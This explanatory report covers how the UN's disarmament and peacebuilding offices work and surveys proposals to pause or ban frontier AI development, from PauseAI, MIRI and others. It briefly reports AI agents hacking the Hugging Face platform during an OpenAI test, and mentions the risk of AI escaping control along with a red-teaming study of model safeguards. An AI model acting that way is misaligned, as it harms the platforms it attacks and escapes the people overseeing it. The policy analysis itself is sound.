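# An AI agenda for the United Nations disarmament and peacebuilding offices: the proposals and the UN's record with new technologies

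## What do the UN's disarmament and peacebuilding offices do, and who sets their agenda?

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) belong to the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff that works under the Secretary-General. UNODA supports governments' talks on weapons, and DPPA works to prevent and end armed conflicts. Campaigners, scholars, former officials and some governments want the UN to slow or restrict the development of artificial intelligence, and one way it might do so is through these two offices. Some want a moratorium, which halts an activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met, while others want a prohibition, which is a ban with no built-in end, usually in a treaty. Neither office can declare a moratorium or a prohibition. Both work for the UN's 193 member states, which decide what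 the offices work on.

### The two offices

UNODA dates from 1982, when the General Assembly's second special session on disarmament recommended setting it up. For part of the 1990s it was part of the Department of Political Affairs, DPPA's forerunner, and it took its present name in 2007. Most of its work is organizing meetings, preparing papers and giving advice for the bodies in which states discuss weapons. These include the General Assembly and its First Committee, which is open to all member states and deals with disarmament and international security; the Disarmament Commission, which deliberates and makes recommendations; and the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva whose purpose is to negotiate treaties.

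UNODA also supports states' work under existing treaties, including the ban on biological weapons and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's parties use it to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Separate organisations carry out routine inspections; the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear material.

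The disarmament chapter of the UN's *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) describes weapons of mass destruction, nuclear weapons above all, as UNODA's primary concern. It also gives the office a role in helping states with developments in science and technology that affect international security, which is where a proposal on AI would most naturally fit. The chapter lists every resolution that the office acts on. Some cover autonomous weapons, AI in the military domain, and science and technology in general, but none is devoted to the training of general-purpose AI models. UNODA would therefore need a new instruction from states, or a very broad reading of an existing one, to work on an AI moratorium.

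DPPA's work is wider and more political. According to the political affairs chapter of the UN's *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), it leads the UN's work on mediation, electoral assistance and "good offices", the use of the Secretary-General's standing to get hostile parties talking. It oversees special envoys and special political missions, which are mostly civilian operations in countries or regions at risk of conflict. It also serves as the Security Council's secretariat, manages the Peacebuilding Fund and supports the Peacebuilding Commission, a group of member states that advises on countries recovering from war. According to the UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025), the department carried out 170 mediation support assignments in 2024 and helped with a third of the elections held worldwide that year.

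DPPA's list of mandates begins with two articles of the UN Charter. Article 33 obliges parties to a dangerous dispute to seek a peaceful settlement. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that, in the Secretary-General's opinion, may threaten international peace. Article 99 is more relevant to anyone who hopes to raise AI through this department because it gives the Secretary-General a rare power of initiative, though only to bring a matter to the Council's attention.

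The department's future structure is unsettled. A 2025 UN reform plan mentioned a "substantial reorganization" of DPPA and the peacekeeping department, but Global Observatory's *The UN80 Proposals on Peace and Security* (2025) pointed out that the plan did not explain what this would involve.

### Who decides, and what the offices can start themselves

A UN mandate is a decision by member states that instructs a UN office to do a stated task. Member states restated their control over mandates in March 2026, when the UN General Assembly adopted *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026). The resolution calls decisions on mandates the "exclusive prerogative" of member states and leaves the secretariats a supporting role. It passed by 168 votes to 4, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia against, according to UN India's *UN General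 Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026).

Some states object when they think UNODA is going beyond what member states have mandated. The UN Committee for Programme and Coordination's *Draft report* (2025) records how governments reviewed the office's work plan in May 2025. Several praised UNODA for acting in "strict accordance with mandates". One delegation complained that the plan cited *Securing Our Common Future*, the Secretary-General's disarmament agenda, because member states had not developed it. A delegation also held that UNODA should not deal with civil society on disarmament unless member states authorised it. Another complaint concerned the phrase "treaty-making conferences", which had no precedent in disarmament forums. Each objection came from a single, unnamed delegation, and the committee's conclusions took up none of them. Still, such close scrutiny will make UNODA careful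 about campaigning for a halt to AI development.

The offices have some room to act on their own initiative. Rule 112 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* allows the Secretary-General, or an official acting for the Secretary-General, to speak or write to any Assembly committee at any time on a question it is considering. Officials can also brief delegations and help them draft. UNODA's plan for 2026 includes closer ties with academia and the private sector, so an informal meeting between diplomats and AI developers would not be unusual. Departments can also set up small projects. In January 2020, DPPA launched its Innovation Cell, a team that tests new technologies for use in mediation and conflict prevention, which it describes as a response to a call from the Secretary-General.

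The larger initiatives go out under the Secretary-General's name, but the offices do much of the drafting. When the General Assembly asks for a report on a subject, the Secretariat gathers states' views and writes conclusions, which can become the starting point for the next round of talks. Public appeals are a weaker way to influence the agenda. The Secretary-General has called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In the 2025 resolution on the subject, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), states merely "noted" those calls, which in UN drafting commits nobody to them. They asked the CCW's parties to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

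### From proposal to mandate

A government that wants the Assembly to take up AI development can pursue this in two ways. One is to request a new agenda item, which is a subject that member states have formally agreed to take up in a UN body. UN organs and the Secretary-General can also make such requests, according to the UN Editorial Manual's *Documents relating to agendas of principal organs*. The UN issues the provisional agenda 60 days before a session opens. Supplementary requests can follow until 30 days before the opening, and later requests are possible even during the session. Each request needs an explanatory memorandum, and many have a draft resolution attached.

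The request then goes to the General Committee, a steering group made up of the Assembly's president, its 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of its six main committees. Five of the vice-presidencies belong to the permanent members of the Security Council. Under the General Assembly's rules, the committee can recommend that the Assembly include the item, reject it or postpone it to a future session, but it may discuss the item's substance only where that bears on its recommendation. The Assembly makes the final decision. If it debates whether to include an item that the committee has recommended for inclusion, it hears at most three speakers on each side.

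The other, quicker way for a state to raise a subject is to submit a draft resolution under an existing agenda item, of which the First Committee has many. A resolution can also keep its subject under discussion, as the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons did by placing an item of that name on the provisional agenda for 2026.

The Assembly then assigns each item to one of its main committees or keeps it for the full Assembly, on the General Committee's recommendation. This decision largely settles which part of the Secretariat will do the work. An item on AI and international security would go to the First Committee and so to UNODA, while an item on AI and economic development would probably go elsewhere.

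In 2025 the First Committee held a general debate from 8 to 17 October and thematic discussions until 28 October, then voted on drafts between 30 October and 6 November. The period for submitting drafts is short. For the 2026 session, the deadline was noon on 15 October.

Under rule 153, a committee may not recommend a resolution that involves spending without a cost estimate from the Secretary-General, as the UN Editorial Manual's *Documents relating to programme budget implications* explains. The budget division gets at least 48 hours to review a final draft. The UN's guide for committees, *Overview of Programme Budget Implications process by the Main Committees* (2018), gives examples of wording that may trigger a cost, such as a request for a new report or a decision to convene a working group. Adding "within existing resources" does not remove the cost. Once the committee has adopted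 the draft, the estimate goes to an advisory committee on budgets and to the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, which tells the full Assembly what the proposal would cost before the Assembly votes.

The March 2026 resolution added an earlier step. A state that proposes a new mandate must now supply a short concept note that covers, among other things, the rationale, existing mandates in the area, the indicative cost, a lead office and a timetable. The Secretariat will help with the note on request, so UNODA or DPPA can legitimately help shape a proposal before it is public. States also agreed to put review clauses in all new mandates, and encouraged reviews every three to five years. They were also starting to review old mandates for ones to merge or retire, so this is an awkward time to propose a large new task.

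After the cost estimate the committee votes, then the full Assembly votes, and if both approve, the office has its mandate.

### Majorities and consensus

The First Committee decides by a majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. In 2025 it adopted 63 draft resolutions and decisions, 49 of them by recorded vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Delegations asked for 160 separate votes on texts or parts of texts, which the committee's rapporteur took as a sign of continuing division. This voting record is hard to reconcile with UNODA's plan for 2026, which assumes a political environment "supportive of disarmament efforts".

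The full Assembly can require a larger majority. Under the Charter, decisions on important questions need two-thirds of members present and voting, according to a UN legal opinion on the rules, and the Charter's list of such questions includes recommendations on keeping international peace. Judging by recent votes, this requirement would not stop a disarmament text. The UN's account of the 2025 session reports 12 Assembly votes, and the closest was 123 to 52 (70% in favour), on a text against placing weapons in outer space.

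A majority cannot make the states that voted against a resolution go along with it. A resolution on keeping human control over nuclear command systems that use AI passed by 118 votes to 9, but France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it.

The Conference on Disarmament and the CCW work by consensus instead, meaning a decision passes only if no participating state objects. The Conference last completed a treaty negotiation in 1996, on a nuclear test ban, but India blocked consensus on the text and supporters had to take it to the General Assembly. China and Russia submitted a draft treaty on space weapons to the Conference in 2008, and in 2025 the Assembly was still urging an "early commencement" of substantive work on an updated version.

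The voting rule is only partly to blame for this, because a country that objects to a treaty in Geneva could also refuse to sign one that a majority had written in New York. Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and that an arms agreement without them is worth little. Critics reply that those powers can then take part for decades without agreeing to anything. The defenders' argument has some force for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because a few countries do most of the development.

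States often hand a difficult subject to a smaller or more specialised group first. States appoint the members of a group of governmental experts. Some of these groups have seats for only a few states, while the CCW's group on autonomous weapons is open to all the treaty's parties. Any member state may join an open-ended working group ("open-ended" refers to membership, not duration). The Assembly can create either kind of group by majority vote, but the groups normally adopt their reports by consensus. A majority in the Assembly can therefore start a process on AI, but a single government can later prevent the group from agreeing on a report.

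### What binds states

Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so they put no legal duty on governments even when they use a word like "demands". But the Assembly controls the UN's budget and directs its staff, so a resolution that recommends a pause to governments could also oblige UNODA to write a report on it or service a working group.

Treaties bind only the states that join them. In 2025 the Assembly voted 119 to 45 to repeat its call for all states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which then had 74 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. A moratorium can also rest on a political promise, which governments can make quickly and without any UN body, but can drop just as quickly.

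The Security Council is the one UN organ that can impose a duty on every member state without its consent. Under Article 25 of the Charter, members must carry out the Council's decisions, though not everything it adopts is binding. The Council used this power in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which is among UNODA's mandates and requires all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. In principle, it could order a halt to some kind of AI development in the same way. That would take nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, two of which, the United States and China, are home to the leading AI developers.

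## What exactly has been proposed?

No published proposal appears to name UNODA or DPPA as the place for an AI moratorium, and no member state appears to have tabled a resolution giving either office the job. Most advocates of a halt work outside government. They include campaign groups such as PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They usually address governments as a whole, or the United States and China, and don't specify which part of the UN, if any, would do the work.

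Member states have asked for much less. In a 2025 resolution on military AI, they asked UNODA to summarise a three-day exchange of views, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. Even that draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

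Governments have come closest to such a proposal in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed in September. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not say whether those states could then order a halt, and they name no UN office.

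In November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

António Guterres also used his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General to urge leaders to regulate AI, Reuters reported (Slodkowski, 2026). In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed Guterres's call for "responsible pacing" but went further, asking every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Each government would impose the halt under its own law, and Aguirre gave no date or condition for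 ending it.

### Calls from within the UN

The two best-known calls for an AI moratorium from inside the UN came from its human rights side. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on "lethal autonomous robotics", an earlier term for autonomous weapons. Heyns warned that letting machines decide whom to attack "also risks taking humanity out of the loop", a line quoted in Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025).

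Heyns wanted every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using these weapons until states agreed on an international framework for them. Each government would have policed its own forces and manufacturers. The moratorium would have covered only one type of weapon, so ordinary AI research could have continued. Heyns gave UNODA no part in it, but the office soon became involved with the subject because states took it up in the CCW.

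In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a broader proposal. She called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards were in place, and for a ban on applications that cannot comply with human rights law. She was more specific about remote biometric recognition in public places, such as live facial recognition, which authorities could use only after showing that their systems met privacy standards and had no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination. Her proposals would not have stopped companies from training more powerful models.

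In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief of July 2023, Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapon systems that work without human control and cannot be used lawfully, and would regulate all other autonomous weapon systems. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2024) summarises his wider aim as preventing the weaponization of new technologies and keeping their use peaceful and responsible. The proposed ban would not cover chatbots or coding agents.

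The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the Secretary-General, came closer to addressing frontier AI. Guterres asked the Board to spend 2024 and 2025 considering how science and technology might affect international security by 2045. UNODA and the UN's disarmament research institute helped design the exercise. Board members used "futures wheels", a brainstorming method for tracing the direct and indirect effects of a trend.

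In its final report, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025), the UN board briefly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. It warned that a poorly controlled AGI could make decisions that lead to large-scale harm, and described the risks as "potentially existential". It suggested that the UN could bring scientists and companies together to discuss safeguards, including "kill switches". The board also considered a permanent UN body to monitor science and technology, but decided that the idea needed more discussion.

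Some of the Board's formal recommendations would bring work to UNODA, which supports both the First Committee and the Disarmament Commission. The Board called for structured discussions of military AI in the First Committee and guiding principles on emerging technologies from the Disarmament Commission. It also urged states to agree on how to categorise the risks of new technologies, as a basis for measures "such as regulation or prohibition", and suggested that they consider a framework instrument for particular technologies, with the CCW as an example. The recommendations are not binding, but a government that wanted to raise frontier AI in the First Committee could quote them in its explanatory memorandum, and other delegations would find it hard to argue that the subject falls outside disarmament.

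### A special session on artificial general intelligence

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA) is an association of former Assembly presidents. It is not a UN organ, so it cannot request an agenda item. An expert panel wrote *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) for UNCPGA. The panel called for immediate, coordinated international action with UN support, starting with a special session of the Assembly.

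In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council, Jerome Glenn, who chaired the panel, lists what the session would consider (Glenn, 2026). An observatory would track research that might lead to AGI and give member states early warnings. A certification system would check that AGI systems were secure, under control and not deceptive. A framework convention would set shared objectives, with flexible protocols for managing risks and sharing benefits. The panel also wanted a feasibility study on a UN agency for AGI, because it thought AGI far more complex to manage than the nuclear systems that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with.

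The list does not include a halt. Certification could amount to one if states barred developers from training or releasing a system without a certificate, but Glenn's summary does not propose such a ban. The panel gave neither UNODA nor DPPA a named role in the list.

Progress has been slow. A special session needs a request from the Security Council or a majority of UN members. In May 2026, Glenn still listed the session under "For Discussion", along with a draft resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing" that would carry out the feasibility study.

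The slides also relay a discouraging message from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whom Glenn describes as chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Bengio reported that the panel had no working group on AGI, that its members worried much more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and that some resisted any discussion of humans losing control of AI. A special session would have trouble agreeing on a halt if the UN's own scientists did not accept the main reason for one. The panel's views may have changed since. By September, after AI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, the panel was warning that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre.

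### Red lines, conditional pauses and a global pause

More than 300 public figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched during the Assembly's 2025 session. The signatories called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. They wanted governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*.

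A red line is a prohibition on what AI systems can do or how people can use them. In a post on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers explain that the campaign does not endorse particular lines. They argue that red lines are the minimum that even rival governments can agree on. Leaving the lines unspecified may well be the best way to collect signatures, but it means that nobody can tell whether the agreement would stop any training runs. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda that followed the launch, lists the agreement's design and legal drafting as work still to be done.

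Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten made a more specific proposal, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Its rules would apply to models trained with more than a set number of calculations (FLOP), known as a compute threshold. Developers could exceed the threshold under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that test models, would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' security and governance. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

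PauseAI would reverse that default. According to its own announcement, *A new phase for PauseAI*, the group began in May 2023 and had grown to over 600 members, with chapters in 13 countries and funding from the Future of Life Institute. PauseAI (2024), last revised in October of that year, proposes a treaty for all UN member states that would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the treaty would also stop work on their successors. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, could continue.

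A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any of three tests: more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or capabilities that developers or regulators expect to exceed GPT-4's. The capability test matters because training has become more efficient. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than half of PauseAI's compute limit, yet it outperforms the original GPT-4 on difficult reasoning problems. But the capability test would require predicting a model's capabilities before training began, and a developer who wanted to go ahead would have a strong incentive to underestimate them.

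PauseAI proposes a new international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would approve model releases and all training runs above a certain size. It suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, and a model that size can run on a phone. To catch secret training, governments could track chips, monitor electricity use, inspect data centres and chip factories, and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI expects leaders to agree on the treaty at a summit, and gives the UN's existing offices no task. It also thinks individual countries should pause without waiting for a treaty, starting with the United States.

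In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group calls the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and explains that a movement needs one clear demand to rally behind.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

MIRI's researchers have drafted the strictest of these proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely, which they expect could take decades. They believe that developers are not on track to make such a system safe and that it could cause human extinction.

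The proposal sets two compute thresholds. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and be monitored, and below 10²² FLOP they would face no restrictions. The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 already slightly exceeded it in 2025. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

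A compute limit alone would not work for long, because better algorithms and data yield more capable models from the same amount of computing. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make cheating harder to detect. This is its most intrusive feature, since it would bar computer scientists from parts of their field, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

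Checking the compute limits would in theory be more straightforward, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into them.

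An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that a coalition of the two countries could draw in or suppress almost everyone else. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Enforcement would include sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would forgo some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead and risk leaks of sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

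In this structure the UN's offices would have no governing role, but they might provide a venue for negotiations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on the same danger, cites precedents from nuclear history. States settled the IAEA's statute at a conference at UN headquarters and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty through a disarmament committee linked to the UN, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their arms reductions directly with each other.

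### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Who decides | How to check | Role of UNODA and DPPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns (2013) | Testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots | States agree on a framework | Each state | Each state polices itself | None |
| Bachelet (2021) | Sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights | Adequate safeguards exist | Each state | Left to states | None |
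| *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023) | Autonomous weapons without human control | No built-in end | States, by treaty | Left to the treaty | UNODA supports the talks |
| Advisory Board (2025) | No halt to AGI; talks on safeguards | Does not apply | Member states | Does not apply | UNODA would support talks on military AI |
| UNCPGA | No halt | Does not apply | Special session of the Assembly | Certification | None named |
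| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Behaviours or uses still to be chosen | No end stated | Governments, by agreement | "Verifiable", method open | None named |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Development that auditors find too risky | Risk becomes acceptable | Network of AI safety institutes | Audits | None |
| PauseAI | Training of general AI beyond GPT-4 | Safety guaranteed, with democratic control | New international agency | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | None named |
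| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Superintelligence can be built safely | Council led by the US and China | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence | No governing role |

None of the proposals that give UNODA a role would slow the training of general-purpose models. The proposals to slow training rely on new institutions or on the great powers. Anyone who wants UNODA or DPPA to lead on a moratorium would have to write most of the text from scratch.

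### How would a pause end?

A moratorium needs an end, but most of these authors write far less about that than about the restrictions. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examines the problem directly in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement capping training compute. The parties could loosen the cap in steps, by raising the limit, or end it altogether.

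Finke reviewed the main agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and treaties on climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on "extraordinary events", and North Korea invoked similar terms in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal that many parties still do not recognise. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a departing state must give three months' notice and a statement to the Security Council. If an AI treaty copied that rule, DPPA, as the Council's secretariat, would handle the paperwork for withdrawals.

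Finke judges possible exit conditions by four standards: whether they track the danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is clear and has precedent, but it tracks the danger poorly, since the danger may be as great on the last day as on the first. Developers could also spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

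One way to measure progress would be to require a highly capable system that resists paid attackers trying to make it produce harmful output. In an experiment of this kind by Zou and colleagues (2025), which Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them broke through on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke through on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the closed test would have lifted the pause too early.

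By these standards, Heyns's condition was clear, since everyone would know whether states had agreed on a framework. But even a weak framework would have ended the moratorium. Each government could have defined Bachelet's "adequate safeguards" as it wished, except in the case of biometric recognition, where the burden of proof lay with the authorities. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs no general exit condition because the institutes would decide when to lift each pause. They would need a shared definition of acceptable risk, however, and governments may not want to let testers set it.

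PauseAI would let training resume only with guaranteed safety and democratic control, and it accepts that training should never resume if researchers cannot solve the safety problem. Its proposal has no rule for how its agency would decide, by vote or by consensus, that safety was guaranteed. The default in international law favours a long halt. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, parties can end a treaty that has no exit clause only if all of them consent, so a single government among nearly 200 members could keep it in force. A state can withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right.

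Scher and colleagues describe how the halt would end in the most detail. According to Finke, their conditions include an "established consensus" that methods for making superintelligence safe work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution. All three leave room for dispute. Researchers who disagree today about whether the danger exists will not easily agree that it has passed. Finke expects some governments to hesitate to sign if a council of experts had to certify the consensus, because they would see this as a loss of sovereignty. If the joint project needed a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

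Finke would therefore postpone the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening it. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

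This is the most complete exit plan proposed, and it favours whichever party is most eager to resume training. A government that wanted to restart could reject every set of conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Scher and colleagues' plan could instead favour the more cautious side. If the council needed both founding members to agree before it relaxed the limits, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by saying it was unconvinced.

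## How did military AI reach the disarmament agenda, and what has come of it?

Resolutions on the military use of AI have gone through the First Committee, but no proposal to slow AI development, a more ambitious goal, appears to have done so. UNODA ran a meeting on military AI 18 months after the first resolution, which is quick for disarmament diplomacy. The process moved quickly in large part because the resolutions required little of anyone.

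### From summits to a resolution

Governments first discussed military AI at conferences outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted one on responsible military AI in 2023, which ended in a "Call to Action", and South Korea hosted another in 2024, which ended in a "Blueprint for Action". In autumn 2024 the two countries submitted a joint draft resolution to the First Committee under an existing agenda item, "General and complete disarmament".

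The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia opposed it, and the United States voted in favour. The text mentioned the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and military AI spreading to armed groups, and encouraged states to address the opportunities as well as the challenges. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239.

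In the resolution, states affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies at every stage in the life of a military AI system. They also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and summarise them in a "substantive report", with a catalogue of proposed rules. The report was to focus on matters other than autonomous weapons, which already had their own talks under the CCW.

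### A report from 31 governments

UNODA wrote to every member state on 12 February 2025, and the views it received by 11 April appear in the United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025, A/80/78). Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin call it the Secretary-General's first report on AI in the military domain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

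Only 31 of the 193 member states replied in time, along with the European Union. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom were among them, but the United States was not. Egypt was the only African government to reply. UNODA also heard from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a dozen civil society groups and a few research bodies. Microsoft was the only company to reply, although the private sector largely drives the technology's development, according to the report.

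The replies fill most of the report's 151 pages, and UNODA's summary of them takes up less than a tenth. In the summary, UNODA rarely identifies who holds which view. It uses phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed", which are standard in UN drafting and protect the office from complaints of bias. But because of them, readers cannot tell from the summary how many supporters a proposal had.

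Governments saw military benefits in AI, including faster analysis of intelligence, more accurate operations with fewer civilian casualties, and better monitoring of ceasefires and arms control agreements. Their worries included shorter decision times, commanders who trust a machine too readily, and accidental escalation. Some also feared that AI could help armed groups develop biological weapons, a danger that comes at least as much from civilian models as from military ones.

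The proposals in the summary do not include a moratorium on development. Some states asked for a precautionary approach covering the whole life of a system, starting before its design, which could in principle restrict development. But the summary also records a preference for rules based on how people use AI "rather than on the technology itself", a warning against stigmatising the technology, and concern that regulation could hold back innovation or deny developing countries the peaceful uses of AI.

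States disagreed about almost every next step. Some wanted a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law. Some proposed a dedicated open-ended working group, but at least one government thought it was the wrong time for any new UN process. Several favoured the Disarmament Commission. Others wanted to assign the subject to the CCW's expert group, but critics replied that the group's mandate is narrow and many states are not parties to the treaty.

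States were split, and no majority had asked for a dedicated process on military AI. In his conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless recommended that the Assembly take "concrete steps" that autumn towards a "dedicated and inclusive process". He also urged states to examine how civilian AI was entering military use.

### What states did with the recommendation

South Korea held a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, in which about 80 states and observers took part. In October, South Korea and the Netherlands returned to the First Committee with a second draft and more than 60 co-sponsors. They proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, much less than Guterres had recommended. The exchanges would be open to all states and to international organisations, academics, campaigners and companies.

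States also gave UNODA a narrower writing task. In 2024 they had asked for a substantive report, which left room for the Secretary-General's conclusions. This time they asked for a "written factual summary" of the exchanges, as UNODA quotes the resolution, a format that leaves little room for recommendations. The Dutch delegate defended the gradual approach by saying that some governments were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national positions. The sponsors had no fixed endpoint in mind and wanted states to settle on one together.

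The Geneva meeting would cost about $77,600, mostly for interpretation and documents, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript of the session. UNODA's share was $9,500, to send two staff members. The Secretariat said it would try to find the money within its existing budget, and warned that its ability to do the work depended on having enough cash.

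Even so, some states opposed parts of the draft. On 6 November 2025 the committee voted separately on 14 of the draft's paragraphs and kept them all by wide margins. The paragraph that fixed the length of the meeting and opened it to campaigners and companies drew the most opposition, with four votes against. The committee then approved the full text by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

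### Why the United States and Russia objected

The United States had changed its vote from yes to no in a year. Its delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over US forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate also denied that human rights law was relevant to the subject, pointed to the Pentagon's policies on autonomy and AI ethics, and offered to discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN.

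This objection is hard to defend as a description of resolution 80/58, because a three-day conversation and a factual summary don't control anything. It is more reasonable as a prediction, because the sponsors had deliberately left open where the talks would lead, and some governments had told the Secretary-General that they wanted a binding framework. In any case, better drafting would not satisfy a government that rejects the UN as the venue. A moratorium would also give the United States a much stronger version of the same objection, since it would restrict the technology.

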